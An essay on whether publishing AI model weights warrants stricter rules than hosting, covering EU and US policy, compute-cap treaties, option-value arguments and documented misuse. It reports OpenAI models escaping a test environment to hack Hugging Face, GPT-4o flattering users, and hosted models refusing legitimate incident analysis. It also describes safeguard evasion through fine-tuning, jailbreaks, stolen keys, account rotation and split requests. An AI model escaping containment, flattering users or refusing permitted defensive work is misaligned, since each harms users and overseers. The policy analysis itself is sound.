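# Whether the higher risk of released AI weights justifies heavier restrictions

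## Open-weight models, hosted models and the rules for each

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). ChatGPT and Claude are hosted. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are open-weight. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether publishing weights should face stricter rules than offering a hosted service. Supporters of stricter rules point out that nobody can recall downloaded weights or monitor what people do with them. Opponents reply that such rules violate equal treatment, or that the burden falls on the developers and countries that should least have to bear it.

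### What a download contains

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions fit its data, a process that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Running the finished model takes far less. It requires only the weights, a description of how they connect, and enough hardware to do the arithmetic. Anyone who copies the weights therefore gets the trained model without paying for the training.

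A hosted model runs on the developer's machines, and users send it text and receive replies without access to the weights. The developer can log and filter these exchanges, close a user's account, repair the model or switch it off. Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, can therefore be trained into the model, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests, or added around it as filters on its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the safeguards trained into it, because the filters remain on the developer's servers.

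Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, usually with a small fraction of the original data and computation. A firm can fine-tune a downloaded model on its own records without sharing them. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, sometimes by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for ordinary purposes. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of hosted models, but they run it on their own machines, where they can inspect the data and refuse the work.

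In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to the common practice of calling any downloadable model "open source". It divides a model into training data, weights and code. An open-weight release includes only the weights. An open-source release adds the training code and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer built the dataset, which lets outsiders study how a model came to behave as it does. For example, researchers working on Olmo, an open-source model from the institute Ai2, inserted new facts into its training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot them, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

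The weights matter most for risk because they are enough to run and alter a model. Licence terms add little protection. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

### A ladder of restrictions

"Heavier restriction" can mean anything from required paperwork to a criminal offence. Proposals include, from lightest to heaviest, disclosure, pre-release testing, a lower danger threshold, delayed release, access for vetted users only, and prohibition.

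Disclosure rules require a developer to document what data went into a model, how it performed in tests and what risks remain, for a regulator or the people who will build on it. This takes roughly the same amount of staff time whether or not the weights are made public.

In pre-release testing, the developer or a government institute measures whether a model can, for example, write working attacks on computer systems or guide a novice towards a dangerous pathogen. Some open-weight developers have done this voluntarily. When OpenAI prepared its first open-weight language model since 2019, it promised to test the model against its Preparedness Framework, an internal protocol for dangerous capabilities, and then postponed the release on safety grounds. Testing needs to be more thorough when the weights will be released, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies the way it can quickly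 repair a hosted model. Users can also fine-tune a downloaded model, so testers need to know what it can do both as released and after someone has removed its refusals.

Unlike these two demands, a lower danger threshold for open weights cannot apply to everybody alike, because a test result that would permit a hosted launch with safeguards would still block publication of the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose something close to this. Most models would stay fully open, and developers would use narrower channels for the few frontier models (the most capable of their time) that cross a defined risk threshold.

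Delayed release means publishing the weights some time after the hosted version, so that defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a copy. Some AI researchers want an enforced gap, called "precautionary friction", according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay that opposes the idea. The burden of a delay would depend on its length, since open models already follow the best hosted ones within months.

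A developer can also give the weights only to vetted users. Özcan and colleagues base this approach on dbGaP and the UK Biobank, two repositories of medical and genetic data that admit credentialed researchers and hold them to security standards. A milder variant is a sandbox, a closed environment in which researchers experiment on a model without holding its weights. Strictly speaking, a model under either arrangement is no longer open-weight. If vetted users can download the weights, a single leak permanently defeats the restriction, as it does with medical data.

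The heaviest restriction is a ban. According to AI Frontiers, members of both parties in the US Congress have repeatedly introduced proposals that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release and make it a crime to upload, or even download, other open models.

Evidence that justifies one of these measures may be far too weak to justify the next. If release is somewhat riskier than hosting, that could support a stricter test without supporting a ban. The measures also affect different people, since a testing duty applies to the developer, while a ban on downloading applies to everyone who might run the model on their own computer, including students.

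### Existing rules often favour release

The European Union's AI Act has the most developed rules on open-weight and hosted models. Article 53, as adopted in 2024, sets four main duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on the model, maintain a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider who releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes its weights, architecture and usage information public is exempt from the first two duties, but not from the other two. The exemption does not require the provider to publish the training data, so a model that the Open Source Initiative would class as only open-weight can qualify.

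The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps regulators count to measure the size of a training run. Above that threshold, Article 55 places the same formal duties on open and hosted models: risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reporting. Open models therefore get lighter treatment than hosted ones only below the threshold. The powers to enforce the Article 55 duties begin on 2 August 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

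The same duties can require different work from developers of open-weight and hosted models. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which helps providers comply with the Act, has a safety chapter that applies only to models with systemic risk, whether open or hosted. Its drafters accepted that a developer can hardly monitor misuse of weights after release, and steered open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Özcan and colleagues worry that in practice this could lead to rigorous scrutiny of closed models and minimal oversight of open models with similar abilities.

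American policy favours open models more plainly. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their ability in cyberattack and defence. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, and it does not distinguish between open and closed ones.

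The framework that White House officials showed to companies on 4 August covers only closed-source models, according to people briefed on it who spoke to Axios. They said a clause also bars reading the framework as a restriction on open models once released. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, had argued for such an exemption at a meeting on 9 June, according to the newsletter Interconnects. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as one for open-weight models made by American companies.

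Exempting open models from a pre-launch review is odd, because their weights are still private at that stage and government testers could examine them on the same terms as any other developer's. Once the weights are public, a bad test result comes too late to stop the release, so an official worried mainly about irreversibility would want to review open models first.

It is hard to establish whether the exemption still stands. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told industry at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua likewise reported, in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), that a model exempt at first might face review after a leap in capability. The government still had not published the framework in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its scope among the things outsiders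 did not know. The press appears not to have reported any change by early December, but officials could amend an unpublished text without outsiders noticing.

Congress has since grown more worried. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen warned that a company can download such a model once, rename it and build it into other products, where it is far harder to trace than foreign telecoms equipment. Yet the committees also complained that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price buyers want. They titled their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative", which points towards more release by American companies.

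Compulsory measures have also applied to hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department cited a possible jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the June directive the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. The controls on model weights that the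 Biden administration had designed in its Framework for AI Diffusion also covered only closed models, as an article in Just Security points out.

Part of the explanation is that the government can order a company to stop serving a model, but achieves little by ordering the withdrawal of a file that thousands of people already hold. According to an article in Just Security, controls on open models will probably be porous, and the Biden exclusion also had political causes, in particular the backlash against Senate Bill 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Scores of businesses publicly supported open weights in the summer of 2026. None of this bears on whether release is safe. If controls fail after publication, any protection must come before it, and the American framework does not restrict open models at that stage.

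### Compute caps and weights already published

Some proposed treaties would act earlier still, by limiting training itself. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and on-site inspectors.

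A cap on new training does not restrict models that already exist. By the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them had public weights. DeepSeek-V3 had used about 3 × 10^24 and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues concede that no treaty could stop people from using such weights, but they think one could stop people from improving them much. They therefore add a second limit of 10^23 FLOP on any run of post-training, meaning training after a model's initial large-scale training. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Without this limit, somebody could train gpt-oss-120B with almost 10^24 more FLOP and stay under the general cap. With it, a single run can add at most about 2 per cent of the computation used to train the original.

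The draft treaty handles large gains in ability better than it handles the removal of safeguards. Its reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP is equivalent to about a week on 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as its unit of measurement. At two to three dollars per chip-hour, renting them for that week costs between five and eight thousand dollars. The House Homeland Security Committee put the price of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computation. By this rough arithmetic, such a job would fall below even the reporting threshold.

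The total amount of training done on a model is also harder to track when its weights are public. Article IV of the draft caps each training run but doesn't settle how to treat a series of smaller runs by different people on the same model. With a hosted model, one company does all the further training and can track the total.

Other drafts set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and by Anthony Aguirre.

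| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Rule for further training of existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that raise capability |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None given |

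A cap of 10^27 FLOP would permit a training run two hundred times the size of the one behind gpt-oss-120B. Even the strict limit on post-training would be hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect computing sites of about 10,000 H100s or more, whereas a hundred fit in a shipping container with no telltale cooling equipment. A hundred H100s running at full capacity would reach 10^23 FLOP in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe merely by running already existed, controls on training would not be enough, and governments would need far more invasive controls on use. Their plan depends on stopping before anyone trains such a model.

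### The argument for heavier restriction

The case for treating release more strictly than hosting has five premises.

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. Nobody can watch or limit what people do with the weights afterwards.
3. Release therefore adds more expected harm than hosting a model of equal capability.
4. Treating release and hosting differently on that ground is not discrimination.
5. It is fair to ask those who would pay for the stricter treatment to do so.

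If all five hold, a government may put heavier restrictions on publishing weights than on hosting an equally capable model. How much heavier these restrictions should be depends on the size of the extra harm and of the restrictions' own drawbacks.

Much of the argument depends on the "therefore" in the third premise. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's severity multiplied by its probability. Losing the ability to recall or monitor a model raises that sum only if the developer would have used that ability to prevent some harm. If an equally capable model is already available for download, one more release may change little. Released models also have to be compared with hosted models as companies actually run them. In July 2026, two OpenAI models whose weights had not been published escaped a closed test environment and carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, including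 a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, as Mitchell reported.

The argument that releasing a model's weights adds risk compares models of equal capability. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten text-generating open models downloaded most in mid-2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. The argument gives no reason to treat that whole range as one dangerous class, or to put a small open model under stricter rules than a far more capable hosted one.

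A government could apply the same limit on residual risk (the expected harm that remains after safeguards) to every developer, instead of writing separate rules for open-weight and hosted models. Open-weight developers would find the limit harder to meet because they cannot rely on filters, account checks or later fixes. Someone who objects to a special rule for open models might accept this one, even though the burden on open-weight developers could be the same. The dispute over discrimination against open models is partly about whether this difference in form matters.

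The first three premises concern only harm. Releasing a model's weights can add more harm than hosting the model, but it can also do more good by letting people keep their data at home, study the model closely or run it without paying a supplier. A restriction takes those benefits away, and under the fifth premise that loss counts against it. The people who lose them may have had no part in creating the danger. In June, Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 overnight on the order of a government they had not elected. A copy of the weights on their own machines would have kept working.

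## Irreversibility

Even developers who publish weights agree that a release cannot be undone. Thinking Machines, a developer that considers safe open models a public good, accepts in its essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that release is irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which published GLM-5.2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describe release as irreversible. People disagree about how much restriction this can justify.

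### Weights, harms and decisions

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) defines an effect as irreversible when restoring the earlier state is impossible, or at best extremely difficult, on a relevant timescale. Irreversibility in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on how one describes the act. Because time runs one way, every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. A couple who spend July in Greece, for example, can never spend that July elsewhere. Calling a release of AI weights irreversible therefore means little until one says what cannot be undone.

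Releasing a model's weights may be irreversible. A developer can delete its download page and ask other sites to remove their copies, which will deter casual users, but anyone who kept a complete copy can still run it and pass it on. A model's size can limit who is able to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, so most people who downloaded that model could do little with it, though their copies will still work when such hardware is cheaper.

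The harm done with a model may be irreversible. A bank can refund money that a criminal used a model to steal, but nothing can bring back people killed by a pathogen that a terrorist used a model to make. A hosted model can also contribute to irreversible harm, and switching it off afterwards does not help the victims.

Irreversibility may refer to the decision to publish weights. A developer that starts by hosting a model can publish its weights later, but it cannot go back to hosting if it then learns something alarming.

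The fact that released weights cannot be recalled has no moral significance on its own. Nobody can recall a published proof or dictionary either, and nobody is worse off for it. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but calls for no special precautions. Permanence matters if what persists does serious damage, or if somebody would later have good reason to reverse the choice.

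Irreparable harm matters in itself, because the victims' loss is final whether or not anyone could have recalled the model. Sunstein adds that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, have no real substitute. People still trade such things against others, so they are not infinitely valuable, but money does not replace them. Losing the chance to reconsider also matters in itself, even if no harm follows, because the decision-maker gives up a later, better-informed choice. Economists worked out how to value that chance in the 1970s.

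### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers when the authorities do not yet know how much either use will be worth. If they preserve the forest now, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot restore it once loggers have cleared it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem, a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. In both cases, keeping the forest has a value beyond its expected benefits as a forest, because it lets the authorities decide once they know more. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action.

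Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation for two periods. Let A and B be the second-period values of developing and preserving, both unknown today. A planner who holds off will learn them and take the better one, so waiting offers the average of the better outcomes, E[max(A, B)]. A planner who ignores the coming information would choose whichever use has the higher average, and expect max(E[A], E[B]). Quasi-option value is the difference:

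E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The value of keeping the option to decide later is never negative, since a planner who has learned the uncertain values can always make the same choice as one who hasn't. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a planner who cares only about average results should give up something to keep the option. It is zero if waiting brings no information, or if no news could change the decision. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

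Irreversibility is also a reason not to promise to publish a model before anyone has tested it, because the promise gives up the option to withhold it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that because weight releases are irreversible, developers should weigh the costs and benefits of each one rather than commit to openness in advance.

### A two-period example

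Suppose an open release brings benefits of 10 per period and hosting brings 6, because fewer people can use or adapt a hosted model. The model proves dangerous with probability p. If it does, an open release causes harm of 150, while the developer of a hosted model withdraws it before it does any harm.

If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing the weights now has an expected value of 20 − 150p. Hosting the model first brings 6 in the first period. In the second, the developer releases the weights if the model is safe and gains 10, or withdraws the model if it is dangerous and gains nothing. Hosting first therefore has an expected value of 6 + 10(1 − p), or 16 − 10p. The two plans are equal when 4 = 140p, which makes p about 2.9 per cent. Above that probability, the developer should wait.

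The 4 is the benefit lost by hosting the model for one period while waiting. The 140 is the net loss that a developer who has waited avoids if the model is dangerous, which is 150 in harm minus the 10 in benefits that even a dangerous open model would have brought in the second period.

A developer could also host the model in both periods and never publish it, which is worth 12 − 6p.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Host and never publish | Host first, publish if safe |
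|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.5 | 11.9 | 15.9 |
| 4% | 14.0 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 11.4 | 15.0 |

When the danger is 4 per cent, a developer who thinks the only choices are permanent release and permanent hosting will release the weights, because release is worth 14.0 and permanent hosting 11.8. Hosting first and deciding later whether to release is worth 15.6. Overlooking that option is the mistake Henry described, and the difference of 3.8 between the two hosting plans is the quasi-option value. A developer who made this mistake would keep choosing immediate release until the danger reached 5.6 per cent, almost twice the correct threshold.

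The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to the size of the harm, even though released weights cannot be recalled in any case. If the harm from a dangerous release were 1,500, waiting would be right whenever the probability of danger was above 0.3 per cent. If the harm were 15, waiting would be right only when that probability was above 80 per cent.

The example also assumes that nobody else releases an equivalent model in the meantime. If somebody does, much of the harm occurs anyway and the wait achieves little.

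The assumption that danger becomes apparent within one period is more doubtful. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme build weapons of mass destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues add that improvements made after release can bring out abilities that early tests missed.

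Suppose one period of hosting exposes only half of the dangerous models, and the developer then publishes the rest. In that case, waiting beats immediate release only if the probability of danger is above 5.7 per cent, and at that level never publishing is better than either. When a trial period reveals little, a temporary delay loses most of its value, and the developer is again choosing between publishing immediately and hosting permanently. A rule to publish only if the model is safe can also make the delay endless if no test can prove safety. To avoid this, the developer needs a lower standard, such as a period of wide use without serious misuse.

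Arrow and Fisher's result also depends on how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that they assumed it comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But people learn some things about a technology only by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning. Waiting postpones benefits, and use is risky because nobody can undo it. In the model, restraint today preserves the option of halting tomorrow. However, the paper also judges the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments premature, on the grounds that further scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

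Hosting avoids part of this dilemma. Millions of people can use a hosted model, and the developer can learn from what they do while keeping the ability to shut it off. But the developer learns less about what strangers would do with the weights after fine-tuning them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models before release by retraining and editing them as a well-resourced criminal might.

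A hosted trial also has dangers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when to pause AI development for extra safety research, and finds that postponing the research is worthwhile only if the added protection later outweighs both the protection given up earlier and the hazard people face while learning. The example assumes that the developer always withdraws a dangerous hosted model in time, which sets that hazard at zero. A company with paying customers may hesitate to withdraw its model. Sunstein recounts a similar worry in American environmental law, where Judge Stephen Breyer argued that officials rarely tear down a project once it is built. Anthropic did switch Fable 5 off overnight in June, but it did so because a government ordered it to.

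### When both choices are irreversible

Sunstein turns quasi-option value into a rule for governments, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators should pay extra to keep the ability to prevent an irreversible harm when they are unsure of its size, likelihood or timing. A later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. International agreements contain similar ideas. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

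The principle's main difficulty is that precautions can be irreversible too. In Sunstein's words, regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A country that cuts its use of fossil fuels may build nuclear power stations, which carry lasting risks of their own, and nobody recovers the money spent on equipment that a rule requires. American courts have faced the same problem. Some appeal courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and halted projects on that basis. They made an exception when halting a project would itself do irreparable damage, such as when closing a logging road would stop crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. The Supreme Court later rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side.

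Sunstein concludes that regulators must compare how likely and how large the irreversible losses are under each choice. The principle can then justify accepting some sacrifice to avoid a release, but it can't show that the sacrifice is worthwhile. He also warns that the burden of keeping the option open may fall on those least able to bear it.

Applied to AI models, this means asking what a government or developer might lose for good by keeping weights private.

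### Losses from withholding

Defenders would bear part of the loss from heavier restrictions. Commey recounts that when Hugging Face's security team needed to analyse the records of the July intrusion, it first tried leading hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. Without a capable open-weight model, it would have needed another way to analyse the records, and damage done during a slow response may be as permanent as damage done with a released model.

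This is one incident without a controlled comparison, and Commey does not claim to know how much difference GLM-5.2 made. A developer could also help defenders without publishing the weights, by giving approved defenders a copy to run privately or by setting up an emergency mode that stops the hosted model from refusing identified responders. These measures would help organisations the developer had approved, but would do little for a volunteer who maintains widely used software and whom nobody thought to include.

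Concentrated power is harder to remedy. If only a few companies hold the most capable models, their customers come to depend on them, and the companies gain revenue, data and political influence. Tse and colleagues say that spreading power beyond a few firms and countries is one of the main benefits of open weights. Commey observes that a company keeps these advantages whether or not withholding its weights makes anyone safer. A company that is supposed to publish its weights once the danger has passed may therefore prefer never to do so.

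Commey includes such losses in a model of release policy. Keeping a model under the developer's control can lead to one-off losses from a compromised provider, political capture or a service failure that hits every user at once. Commey compares permanent control with immediate release, with or without safeguards, and with a period of access for chosen defenders followed by publication. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, permanent control was best in 25.8 per cent of cases when those one-off losses were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7 per cent when they were in the highest. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they show that setting the lasting losses from withholding to zero biases the result towards permanent control.

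The two-period example also leaves them out. If a period of withholding also caused a lasting loss of 10, the loss from waiting would rise from 4 to 14 and the break-even point would rise from 2.9 to 10 per cent.

The size of the loss depends mostly on how long the model is withheld. A model withheld in June can still be released in December. Users will have permanently lost six months of access, and the developer will have had six more months to entrench itself, but neither seems comparable to an epidemic. A permanent rule that kept every frontier model private could change who holds economic and political power for decades. Quasi-option value therefore supports a delay with a definite end much more strongly than it supports a ban, because the value comes from being able to publish later, which a ban rules out.

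### Theft and ageing

A spy or a dishonest employee may also steal hosted weights, and a competitor may copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. If hosting does not keep the weights private, a developer that delays release gives up the benefits of releasing them without keeping the option to withhold them.

Suppose, in the example, that a thief takes the weights during the first period with probability t, and that a stolen dangerous model does as much harm as a published one. The break-even becomes 4 ÷ (140 − 150t). A 10 per cent chance of theft raises it only from 2.9 to 3.2 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance raises it to 6.2 per cent. Waiting stops being worthwhile at every level of danger only when theft is more than about 91 per cent likely. The calculation probably overstates the effect of theft, since a government that steals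 a model has reason to keep it secret, while publication gives it to everyone. Theft is a weak objection to waiting unless security is very poor. It is a good reason to require developers who withhold weights to guard them well, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make protecting weights a priority.

Released weights remain available, but they also become less useful to attackers as defenders acquire better tools. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) supports this view with a game between a developer, a defender and an adversary, calibrated on five models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. Public release gives both the defender and the adversary the newest model, while early release to the defender alone leaves the adversary one generation behind. In the game, welfare depends on the gap in ability between the two sides, not on how capable the models are. If that is right, criminals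 can do little harm with an old model once defenders have a much better one.

The argument works best for cyberattacks, because defenders can use a newer model to find and repair the weaknesses that attackers could exploit with an older one, though this protects only the systems that someone has repaired. It works less well for biology, because instructions for making a pathogen stay just as effective when a better model appears, and a vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software update. If evaluators decide that a model already in circulation is too dangerous, the only remedy Tse and colleagues see is to strengthen the defences around it.

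Where ageing does reduce the danger, it favours a short delay over immediate release. Most of the harm would come in the first months, before defenders catch up, and a developer that hosts the model during those months avoids it. But defenders have to use the time. Commey gives the chance that a head start of τ years succeeds, meaning that chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the weights come out:

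μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and λ is the rate at which attackers find an equivalent. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely improves the odds.

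## Loss of monitoring and control

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses most of its control over how people use the model, but other companies can take over parts of that control whenever people run the model on those companies' machines. The second premise of the argument for heavier restriction, that nobody can watch or limit what people do with a released model, is therefore a little too strong.

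### Who can step in after release

| Control | What a host can do | What others can do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Record every request and reply | A company that serves the model can log its own users |
| Screening | Block harmful requests and replies | The same company can run filters, if it wants to |
| Customer checks | Ask for identification before giving access | A cloud provider can check who rents its chips |
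| Suspension | Close an account | A cloud provider can end its service, but the user keeps the weights |
| Repair | Replace the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a better version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawal | Stop serving the model | A repository can delete its own copy |

Few people own enough chips to run the largest open-weight models, so many users rely on a copy hosted by a company other than the developer. That company can choose whether to keep logs and run filters, as the developer does on its own service. Anzen Research, which audits AI models, tested Kimi K3 on the servers of its Chinese developer, Moonshot, with Moonshot's filter active. It also tested the official weights on a third party's servers, without that kind of filter, and got materially different results. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because the model's reasoning mode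 was on in the tests on Moonshot's servers and off in the others.

A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, but it does not normally read the output of a customer's model. A repository such as Hugging Face can track little beyond the number of downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from that site at over 3 million a month. Nobody knows how many of those copies people use, or what they use them for.

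The developer's greatest loss is the ability to repair a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not have done the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

None of the substitutes works against someone who runs a model privately. That person can switch off any filter supplied with the weights and remove the model's internal safeguards by training it further. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and ran on local models on the service's own premises. Anthropic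 banned the subscriber, which ended Claude's part in the engineering but did not affect the platform.

### What hosts have caught

Anthropic's report covers misuse that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage and fraud to weapons development. Monitoring worked particularly well against influence operations, because their operators plan campaigns and write material with the model before publishing anything, while social media companies usually see only the finished posts. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single account and a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts promoted them. Few real readers had responded by the time Anthropic removed the account behind the sites.

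A host can also learn things that outside investigators would normally have to infer from wreckage. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, its members asked Claude why the flight had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with public and private partners, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

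OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. OpenAI found that these users were mostly speeding up old methods and had not gained novel offensive abilities from its models, so the bans may have prevented only modest harm in those years. The stakes have risen since then, as Anthropic's 2026 cases include lone operators running campaigns against dozens of organisations, which would previously have required a skilled team.

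Screening may prevent more harm than bans do. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Every exchange took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because filters on its stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the researcher had received mainly clerical help.

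In a similar case, according to Anthropic, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) tried to copy Fable's hacking ability by collecting its answers, but gave up when the safeguards degraded the results. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

In both cases the filter pushed a determined user towards a less protected model. That reduces harm if the less protected model is also less capable. If people can download a less protected model that is equally capable, the filter does little more than inconvenience them.

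### What got past them

Customer checks fail when an attacker uses a customer's stolen API key, which works like a password that lets software use a hosted model. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using models accessed entirely through stolen keys, which mixed the activist's traffic with that of the keys' owners. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. In one break-in, the activist copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

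Bans often do not last. A single actor in rural Bangladesh, whom Anthropic did not identify further, rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic also banned a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, after a filter blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The operator was back within days. The platform used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and it reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store the content of conversations.

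Filters can miss harmful work when each piece of it looks ordinary. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work across smaller sessions. A Chinese studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Each conversation looked like harmless role-play, but over two weeks in April 2026 the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people.

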